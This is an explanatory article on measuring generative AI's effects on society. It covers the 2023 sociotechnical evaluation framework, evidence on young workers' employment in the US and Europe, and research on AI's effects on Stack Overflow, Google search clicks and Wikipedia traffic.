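# Measuring the effects of generative AI on society: jobs, public information and the environment

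## What the 2023 framework asks for at the level of society

Systemic impact evaluation measures how an AI system in use affects the institutions, economy, society or natural environment around it. The term comes from research on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Developers test this software before release, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores describe the model, but they don't show whether employers hire fewer young people after its release, whether volunteers stop writing for public websites that a chatbot can replace, or how much electricity generative AI uses overall.

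*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by thirteen researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to make questions about society a regular part of safety testing. It sorts evaluations into three layers according to what they examine. Capability evaluation tests a model or its components in isolation. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens to people when they use the system. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the larger structures into which the system goes. The idea comes from safety engineering, where the older practice was to test each component separately and treat the combined results as a verdict on the whole. That works badly for systems in which people and software interact freely, because the interaction can cause harm even when each part passes its own test.

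### One risk, three measurements

The 2023 framework uses misinformation as an example to explain its three layers. At the capability layer, a tester checks how often a model produces false statements. The TruthfulQA benchmark, for instance, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it picked up from human writing. At the human interaction layer, an experimenter shows the output to people and finds out whether they believe it. At the systemic layer, researchers study whether public trust in the media falls as synthetic content spreads. This requires evidence from whole populations, such as repeated surveys of trust or representative samples of what people in a country read and watch.

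None of these results follows from another. A fake video of a cat scuba diving deceives nobody, but a genuine photograph with a false caption can deceive many people. Trust in the news may hold up even if readers occasionally fall for fakes, because editors and fact-checkers catch most of them. Trust may also fall when few people have been fooled, if knowing that good fakes exist leads people to dismiss real footage. Similarly, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for the people who use them.

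In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. Weidinger and colleagues cite the episode as a case of misinformation harm. It involves every layer of their framework, from the convincing image to the deceived journalists to the market reaction. But it doesn't show whether trust in news fell that year. Researchers would have to measure trust before and after, then show that AI caused any change, rather than an election or a scandal.

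Evaluators can work on the three layers in any order or at the same time, and the borders between the layers are gradual. The third, systemic layer includes local studies as well as national ones, such as a study of how an AI tool changes the care that one hospital provides.

### Effects that no single conversation shows

Weidinger and colleagues argue that testing a model and its users more thoroughly is not enough, because some effects appear only when a great many people use the same system. Their example is creative work becoming more alike. Doshi and Hauser ran an experiment in which some writers received plot ideas from a generative AI system. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and more enjoyable, but that those stories resembled one another more than the stories of people who wrote alone.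 Even a careful evaluator who examined one story at a time would have recorded the improvement and missed the similarity. The review also describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis tools, in which individuals played better but the variety of strategies across the platform shrank.

It is less certain how far this generalises. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment with 300 plots from ten differently prompted AI personas, and concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same AI set up in the same way, not from generative AI itself. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI systems and users. Both criticisms strengthen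 the case for a third layer, because if sameness depends on how a company deploys its product, tests of the model alone will not reveal it.

Other effects are present in individual conversations but too small to detect there. The 2023 framework compares them to the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was good evidence for it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. An experiment with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of including no such case, even though there would be 100,000 cases among a billion users.

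### A count from October 2023

The 2023 framework includes a survey of existing evaluations. It covers every evaluation that its authors and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, coded by risk, type of output and layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary for general readers, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

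A paper or online report was counted if it contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative AI system. An evaluation meant either a set of inputs with a metric or the application of a method, such as a study of users or an organised attempt to provoke harmful output. Requiring results for generative AI lowers the systemic share. Researchers have measured trust, employment and pollution for decades, but a method that nobody had yet applied to generative AI did not count, however suitable it was. ChatGPT had been public for little more than ten months at the cut-off, which left little time for society to change or for anyone to write up the change. The percentages also give the same weight to a benchmark that a small team can build quickly and a study of a national labour market. The 5.3% figure is therefore a share of publications at one date, and the framework paper calls its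 map a snapshot and does not assume that it is complete.

A year later, most of the same group published a conference version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), with a better search. They looked through academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the technical documents of major models, followed citations, and invited submissions through an open form. They kept the same test for inclusion, limited the search to English, moved the cut-off to 15 December 2023 and ended with more than 200 evaluations. They do not restate the percentages, but they still describe human interaction and systemic evaluations as "rare". A 5.3% share of about 200 evaluations would be ten or eleven. They add that these two outer layers are better represented for some risks, including socioeconomic and environmental harm.

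The 5.3% figure is dated, and a larger survey does not update it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release, but deliberately excluded society-level effects. Two 2026 papers offer judgements consistent with the older figure, but no new count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* concludes that safety benchmarks still deal with predefined behaviours of isolated models, and *CIRCLE*, a proposal for evaluating AI in real use, describes broad societal shifts as "largely invisible" to current evaluation.

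### Pilots, impact assessments and forecasts

Weidinger and colleagues group the available methods for the third layer under three headings, and they concede a serious weakness in each.

Staged releases and pilot studies introduce a system in one workplace or institution before everyone gets it. Observers may watch how staff in a hospital use the tool. A company may also run a field experiment that compares employees who have the tool with those who don't. Ideally, the company chooses who gets it at random, which is the best protection against mistaking some other influence for the effect of AI. But results from one hospital may not apply to another, and even a perfect experiment can mislead about general adoption because of equilibrium effects, which appear only when many people or firms use a technology. For example, a writing tool that improves job applications gives the applicants who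 have it an advantage in a trial, but that advantage disappears once every applicant has the tool, because the number of vacancies stays the same.

The framework's reference for this is a study of welfare policy, *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (Lise, Seitz and Smith, 2004), which examined a Canadian scheme that paid people on income assistance to move into stable jobs. The economists built a model of the labour market using general data sets and data on the experiment's control group, who had no access to the payments. The model predicted the outcomes of those who did have access remarkably well. When the economists then used it to include the scheme's feedback effects on the wider market, the cost-benefit result reversed. The reversal was simulated rather than observed, but the model had already passed a demanding test.

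Impact assessments study whole economies, institutions or environments. Some take place before release, as a structured set of questions about possible harm. Most of the evidence comes after release, from interviews, case studies and statistics such as employment figures. AI's effect is hard to isolate in this evidence, because employment changes for many reasons and nobody assigned AI at random. Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, where an outside event gave some people access and not others. One such study compared activity on the programming site Stack Overflow between places with different access to ChatGPT. These events are rare, which limits what researchers can study. The comparisons also require strong assumptions about how the event changed actual use, since people in a country without official access may find a way round the block.

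A common way to analyse such data is difference-in-differences: the change over time in an affected group minus the change in a comparison group. Take some invented numbers. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, hiring falls from 100 to 80. In a comparison group of occupations it falls from 100 to 95. The estimate is

(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −20 − (−5) = −15,

a fall of 15 that the researcher attributes to AI. The other 5 points count as the general state of the economy.

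The method assumes that both groups would have moved together without AI, which economists call parallel trends. Hiring in the affected group would then also have gone from 100 to 95, so the estimated effect of AI is 80 − 95, a fall of 15. Now suppose those employers had hired too many people in the boom years and would have cut back to 88 even without AI. Then the true effect is 80 − 88, a fall of 8, and the estimate is nearly double that. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it can't be confirmed because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

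Another drawback of the subtraction is that it removes any change common to both groups, including changes caused by AI. If AI caused 3 of the 5 points that the comparison group lost, the affected group lost 18 points to AI, but the estimate is still 15. This method can therefore miss an equilibrium effect that spreads through the whole economy, just as a pilot does.

Forecasts and simulations can be done before a system is released. A forecaster can estimate a job's exposure to AI by comparing the tasks that make up the job with what models can do, or can reason from an earlier technology such as industrial robots. The results depend heavily on how the forecaster defines and quantifies a model's abilities. Even a correct estimate of exposure does not show whether workers whose tasks AI can do will get more done or lose their jobs. To determine that, the forecaster needs assumptions about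 how employers will use the system, or data collected after its release.

### Evidence that comes too late

Forecasts are available early but rest on assumptions, while impact assessments are based on real effects and so can only be done after those effects have happened. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence from impact assessments arrives too late to guide the model's development or prevent the harm, and that society may by then be locked into a harmful technology.

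This objection is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology is too embedded in economic and social life to control easily. He gave the example of the car, whose design and use could still be changed in 1908, when no one could foresee the air pollution it would cause. Applied to AI, the objection is that by the time a careful study has accurately described the effects on hiring or public trust, no one will be able to undo them.

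The 2023 framework recommends repeated evaluation. Developers can examine training data and small early versions of a model before release, when changes are easier to make. Evaluators can then monitor effects after release, with each round informing the next. Developers can also alter software after release, unlike cars. According to the framework, this softens the dilemma only "somewhat", and at some cost.

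That seems right but incomplete. Repeated measurement has a practical advantage because, as the worked example shows, calculating a change requires a figure from before it happened. Someone therefore has to collect data early, and companies hold much of the data on use. The argument about updates is weaker, because the difficulty of controlling a technology late is only partly technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it come to obstruct control. A developer can change a chatbot's answers for every user with one update, but that update does not bring back the contributors who have left a public website or give a graduate the first job that an employer decided not to fill.

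## Young workers' jobs: payroll records in the United States and surveys in Denmark

In 2023 economists had two kinds of evidence about generative AI and jobs, and neither included a measurement of employment. One was the exposure forecast. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) went through the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where it could do so for at least 10% of tasks, and about 19% were in occupations where it could do so for at least half. These are estimates of what workers could do with the software, not of adoption, which is the actual use of AI by a worker or workplace. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between the two.

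In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a single software firm that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, which agents could use or ignore. Some agents got the tool months before others, so the economists could compare the two groups. Across 5,179 agents, those with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

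A 14% productivity gain means the same number of problems takes about 12% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.14). The firm could employ fewer agents, or it could keep everyone, offer more support for the same money and sell more software because of it, in which case the job losses might occur at a competitor. The large gain for novices could also affect hiring either way, because beginners who become useful sooner are more attractive to hire, but a firm needs fewer of them if they work faster. Measuring the effect on employment therefore requires counting jobs.

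### Counting jobs at ADP's client firms

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records give each worker's age and job, but not whether the employer uses AI.

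The economists therefore rank occupations by exposure, mainly using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, in the version where GPT-4 judged the tasks. A task counts fully if a chatbot alone would halve the time it takes, and counts half if halving the time would also require software built around the model. For example, an occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully, four count half and two don't count, scores (4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.6. The economists then divide the ranking into fifths. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. Software developers and customer-service representatives also rank high, and nursing aides rank low.

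Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed group had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have risen from 100 to 110. It fell to 89 instead, which is the 19% shortfall given as the headline figure. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

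The 19% is therefore a gap between the two groups rather than a 19% fall in exposed employment, and almost half of it comes from growth in the comparison group. That growth matters because it may include young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. If each group starts with 100 young people, and five who would have gone into exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead, the groups end up at 95 and 105. That is a shortfall of nearly 10%, although only five people changed course and all of them have work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but a graduate whose first job is less exposed would not count as switching. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

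There is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a running update of the series, shows a similar pattern for the year to July 2026. Employment grew by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and by 1.1% in the least exposed, but fell by 1.3% among workers aged 22 to 25.

The difference between exposed and less exposed young workers lies in hiring, where a gap opened after 2022. Firms are not dismissing exposed young workers at an unusual rate. Departures have become rarer at all ages since 2022, and they fell at least as much among young people in highly exposed jobs as among those in the least exposed ones. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in highly exposed occupations.

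The previous version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025), reported a relative decline of 16%, using data to September 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the 19% because it came from a regression that removed shocks common to everyone at the same firm, whereas the 19% is the plain comparison above. On July 2025 data, the regression gave 13% and the plain comparison 15%. By the plain comparison, the shortfall therefore grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months.

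The measure that now leads the paper is simpler and more robust than the regression, but it rules out fewer other explanations. The regression addressed the objection that exposed young people simply happen to work at firms in trouble. After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, its results still pointed the same way but became more sensitive to the choice of sample.

### Education, the pandemic and the national surveys

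The most damaging check concerns education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. (These figures come from firms that the records cover back to 2018. For firms covered since 2021, the estimate drops from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

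The smaller estimate, which controls for education, is more accurate if education captures a separate problem for graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But the economists suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, more easily than knowledge from experience. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Their direct test of this idea doesn't help much, because the link between codified knowledge and slower employment growth among young people also loses statistical significance once they control for education. In occupations with few graduates, however, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, which is evidence that graduates' problems alone don't explain the results.

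Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that conditions in these occupations were worsening before ChatGPT was released. The payroll records partly support this. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal does not explain them. Still, it is hard to assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, because they had diverged so much just before. The payroll researchers wrote in November 2025 that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models were widely used, but they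 no longer make that claim.

Other critics blame interest rates or remote work. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, suggested that interest rates might be responsible, since US rates began to climb in March 2022. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18 points unchanged, but the test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Results on remote work differ between data sets. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and employment. In the payroll records, controlling for remote work reduces the 18 points only to 15.

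The last caveat is that ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. It also leaves out new firms because the set of firms is fixed, so a young developer who joins a start-up instead of a bank counts as a loss. The economists compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. In a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used government employment records and found a similar pattern by age and industry.

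Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, used more recent household survey data and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who want a job but are not looking for one did not change the result. The finding is compatible with the payroll figures if young people shut out of exposed occupations find other work, but it makes the 19% harder to read as a measure of how many are out of work.

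Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI, but they think AI may play a meaningful part. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary published with the revision, they point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also stress that the losses are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in the worker's place, according to records of how people use the chatbot Claude. A graduate surplus or a rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

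### Danish firms with and without chatbots

If AI is why firms hire fewer young people, the decline should be steeper at firms that use it. The payroll study cannot test this because ADP's records do not identify the firms. The nearest substitute is a comparison of US states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but those states also differ from others in many other ways.

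For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In the second round, in late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official registers of monthly earnings, hours and jobs through December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences to compare people who use chatbots with similar people who don't, and workplaces that encourage chatbots with workplaces that don't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

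Chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The estimates centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This held for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and in all 11 occupations. However, people took on new tasks such as checking AI output, and most users spent the time they saved on other parts of the job.

The worker comparison leaves out young people who never got hired, because the survey went to people with jobs. The workplace comparison includes hiring, so it can show effects on them. Humlum and Vestergaard first reproduced the American pattern, finding that early-career employment had declined in exposed Danish occupations. They then separated the decline by whether firms had adopted chatbots and found that the adopters were not driving it. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired, lost and employed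 early-career workers much as other workplaces did, even where the employer also paid for the software and trained people to use it.

This is a serious problem for interpreting the exposure gap as an effect of AI. The gap can appear in the occupations and age group where the theory predicts it, without any extra decline at the firms that adopted AI. The cause may be something else that exposed occupations share, such as their mix of industries or a surplus of graduates.

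The Danish data end before the models of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot exclude an effect that began later. But timing alone cannot reconcile them with the view that AI exposure caused the American gap, because much of that gap had opened earlier. By 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths had reached 13 points on annual averages, out of about 20 by mid-2026, and the Danish decline had also begun.

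Informal chatbot use also complicates the Danish comparison. At workplaces that provided no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job, though only 7% did so daily. If that use reduced the need for junior workers, the reduction would appear in both groups of firms, and the difference between them would understate the effect.

The most important gap in the Danish argument is that comparisons between firms miss effects that reach adopters and non-adopters alike. Suppose that small businesses start writing their own advertising copy with ChatGPT. Every marketing agency then loses customers, whether or not its own staff use AI, so a comparison of agencies finds no effect. Such comparisons can also miss the effect of managers who stop recruiting because they expect AI to do the work soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems, equilibrium effects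 and anticipation, as reasons for caution about studies of adopting firms. They are right, but this defence changes the claim from firms replacing beginners with software to AI reducing beginners' jobs through lost customers and managers' expectations, and neither the payroll records nor the Danish registers can test that.

### France, Germany and 41 countries

In France, too, the results differ depending on whether one compares occupations or firms. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Contract terminations have also fallen, much as in the United States. Yet total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from total employment at other firms. The central bank looked at intensive use because so many firms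 now use AI to some extent. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees early that year and found that 67% used generative AI. The French comparison of firms is a weaker test of adoption than the Danish one because young people are a small part of most workforces, so a firm could cut its junior hiring sharply with little change in its total employment.

Two German research institutes studied much the same question within a month of each other but emphasized different things. The ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an early indicator that compares employment and hiring by age across 140 occupations. Employment of young entrants is falling in highly exposed occupations, while overall employment is steady. The title refers to a strong effect of AI on beginners' job prospects, which a comparison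 of occupations cannot establish.

The IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), from the research institute of the German employment agency, reports that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 29 has fallen 1.2 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in others since 2022. The link is not statistically significant, although it is getting stronger. Among people in their thirties, employment did almost 6 percentage points better in exposed occupations. The institute's researchers think the weak economy explains most of the harm to young workers, whose employment in struggling sectors fell by 4.2% between 2022 and 2025. They see a possible warning about AI in manufacturing and in occupations that don't require a degree, which have not been the focus of public debate.

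German employers also rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring entry-level staff. The ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), a survey with the job platform Stepstone, found that 29% of German personnel managers said they were hiring no entry-level staff. Only 4% of those managers gave AI and automation as a reason. Managers may not recognise every influence on their hiring budgets, but their answers suggest that much of the lack of hiring has other causes.

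*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the largest of the new studies and comes closest to finding an effect of adoption. It draws on 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Chandar is also one of the three economists behind the payroll study. The two researchers counted a company as an adopter if its advertisements involved the use of generative AI, then compared its foreign subsidiaries over time with similar subsidiaries of other companies. Looking abroad helps because a parent company is less likely to have adopted AI in response to the subsidiary's local job market. The weak point is the measure of adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of general tools like chatbots, which people pick up without any change to the job description.

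The fall in the junior share of the workforce at the adopters' subsidiaries resembles the payroll result, but it came mainly from growth in senior jobs. If a subsidiary with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds ten seniors, its junior share drops from 40% to 36% without any junior losing a job. Total employment, if anything, grew slightly. There is also weak evidence that juniors at these firms are moving out of exposed occupations, which would appear as a loss in ADP's exposed groups even if the firms employed as many beginners as before. If so, part of the 19% reflects a change in which first jobs AI-using firms offer, and it remains unproven that these firms are turning young people away.

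## Public knowledge and news: what happened to websites when people asked AI instead

Unlike the employment studies, research on websites sometimes has a comparison group that generative AI had clearly not reached, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in every country and Google added AI answers to its search pages on different dates in different places. Websites also keep dated records of posts and visits, so researchers can see what changed from week to week.

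### Stack Overflow and the sites ChatGPT could not easily replace

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public, and the answers stay online for anyone to read. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead may get help sooner, but nobody else sees the exchange. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines whether ChatGPT led people to post less. It counts questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023, covering 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after it.

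Researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two of them, its Russian-language version and the Chinese site Segmentfault, also cover programming but serve countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Users of the other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, had access to ChatGPT but less reason to use it, because the free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. Using both kinds of site strengthens the comparison because a slump in programming should also appear on the Russian and Chinese sites, and a general loss of interest in English-language forums should also appear on the mathematics sites.

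The economists used difference-in-differences on the logarithm of weekly posts. Their estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is −0.163, a fall of 15% (1 − e^(−0.163)). The effect grew as more people used ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 posts on Stack Overflow were about 25% below the level predicted from the other sites. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which was only marginally significant, so answers must have fallen by more.

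Some people in Russia and China got round the restrictions with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. If the comparison sites lost posts as a result, the estimate is too small, which is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. But other events could bias the estimate in either direction. The effects of the invasion of Ukraine and the Chinese New Year are visible in the posting data, and neither event affected all five sites equally. The result holds without the Russian and Chinese sites, but the comparison then uses only mathematics forums. No choice of comparison site can rule out a change that affected only Stack Overflow in those months, such as a new moderation policy, and 25% is a lower bound only if no such change happened.

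Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or roughly 7,000 a year. They then fell by 20,000 in six months, which would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. The estimated drop remains when the economists allow each site its own long-term trend, so the earlier decline does not explain it.

A survey of 89,184 developers provides weaker support. Those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to post every week than similar developers who didn't. The difference is small, but the survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so anyone who had already left was unlikely to answer.

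### Whether the remaining posts were better

Votes from other users give no sign that ChatGPT absorbed only repetitive or careless questions, which would have been little loss to the public. The share of posts with more negative than positive votes stayed flat. Posting by experienced and inexperienced users fell by about the same amount, a little over 20% relative to the comparison sites, while posting by first-time users fell least, by about 8%. An analysis by Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a sharp drop among new users, so it is still unclear who left first.

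Votes are a crude measure, so Neha Sharma and Simin Li's study, which sorted questions by subject, gives a fuller picture. Questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, about 10,669 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, about 1,672 a month, Knowledge at Wharton reports. The remaining questions were somewhat more original on average, but the increase made up for less than a sixth of the loss. A later concern is that fewer experts will be left to answer them. Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

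### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

Since then Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

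The counts for individual months are imprecise because they exclude deleted questions and vary with the date of the query. For July 2026, the trade site PPC Land found 1,442 questions, while Cornelißen's later query found 1,175. This difference is small compared with the 99% fall since November 2022.

The 99% is not an estimate of AI's effect, as the 25% is, because nobody can extend the original comparison. By 2024 capable models were available in Russia and China and had become much better at mathematics, so the four comparison sites were affected too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues declined to update their estimate for this reason. The later collapse was so fast that AI is the most plausible main cause, but how much of it would have happened anyway is unknown. As people leave a site, those who remain also have less reason to stay.

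Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a reply covered by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community argues that the way people reach knowledge has changed, but the knowledge has not been lost. That is true of the archive, which remains online, but the archive doesn't help with software released this year, for which hardly anyone is now writing public answers.

### Google's AI Overviews and the click that doesn't happen

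Since May 2024, Google has shown many US users an AI Overview, a written answer above the usual list of links. Publishers say readers no longer click through to their sites, while Google says the links in the overviews send people to useful pages.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing records from a representative panel of 900 US adults. In March 2025, panel members made 91,121 visits to Google result pages, about 18% of which had an AI overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. When there was an overview, they clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of visits without one.

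The Pew Research Center researchers do not call the difference causal because Google decides which searches get an overview. Long queries and queries phrased as questions are more likely to trigger one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may need no website, since Google has long displayed short factual answers, whereas someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website. The gap in clicks remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but these controls capture only part of what the searcher wanted. The researchers also collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches had taken place, so some pages may have had an overview at the time of the search but not when they were collected, or the reverse.

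*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of intent. In early 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI overview and moved the other results up to hide the gap. Over 95% of participants in these two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining participants got Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out that the economists treat those results as exploratory.

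When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, so the overview cut clicks by 38%. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected, since the extension changed nothing on those searches. People did not search more often to compensate, and those without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. The paper's revision, which PPC Land dates to June 2026, reports a reduction of 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen later reported in a summary that people who did click stayed on the website no longer than before, contrary to Google's claim that overviews send better visitors.

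The Pew comparison was therefore roughly right. People who saw an overview clicked on at least one outside link in 28% of searches, against 46% when the extension hid it. That is 39% less often, compared with 47% in the Pew data. The trial covered only desktop Chrome users from a paid survey platform, who may not search like everyone else. The 38% drop in clicks applies only to searches with an overview, which were 42% of the total. The figures imply about 16% fewer clicks across all searches.

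### Why Wikipedia lost less

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a much smaller effect on a single large website, Wikipedia. The study compared search engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had made overviews standard in the United States but not in Germany or France during the study, which ended in December 2024. English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German ones and 4.82% relative to French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 15%, and that figure still circulates.

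Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, American search visits fell by 12 to 14%. Comparing traffic article by article removes differences in subject, but not the effects of events that interest one country more than another. In the summer of 2024, Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris hosted the Olympics, which could have raised German and French traffic and made the English articles look worse by comparison.

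Google's AI overviews don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to the overviews. Reddit seldom ranks at the top of ordinary results, but the overviews cite it often, so it may have had fewer clicks to lose and more visibility to gain.

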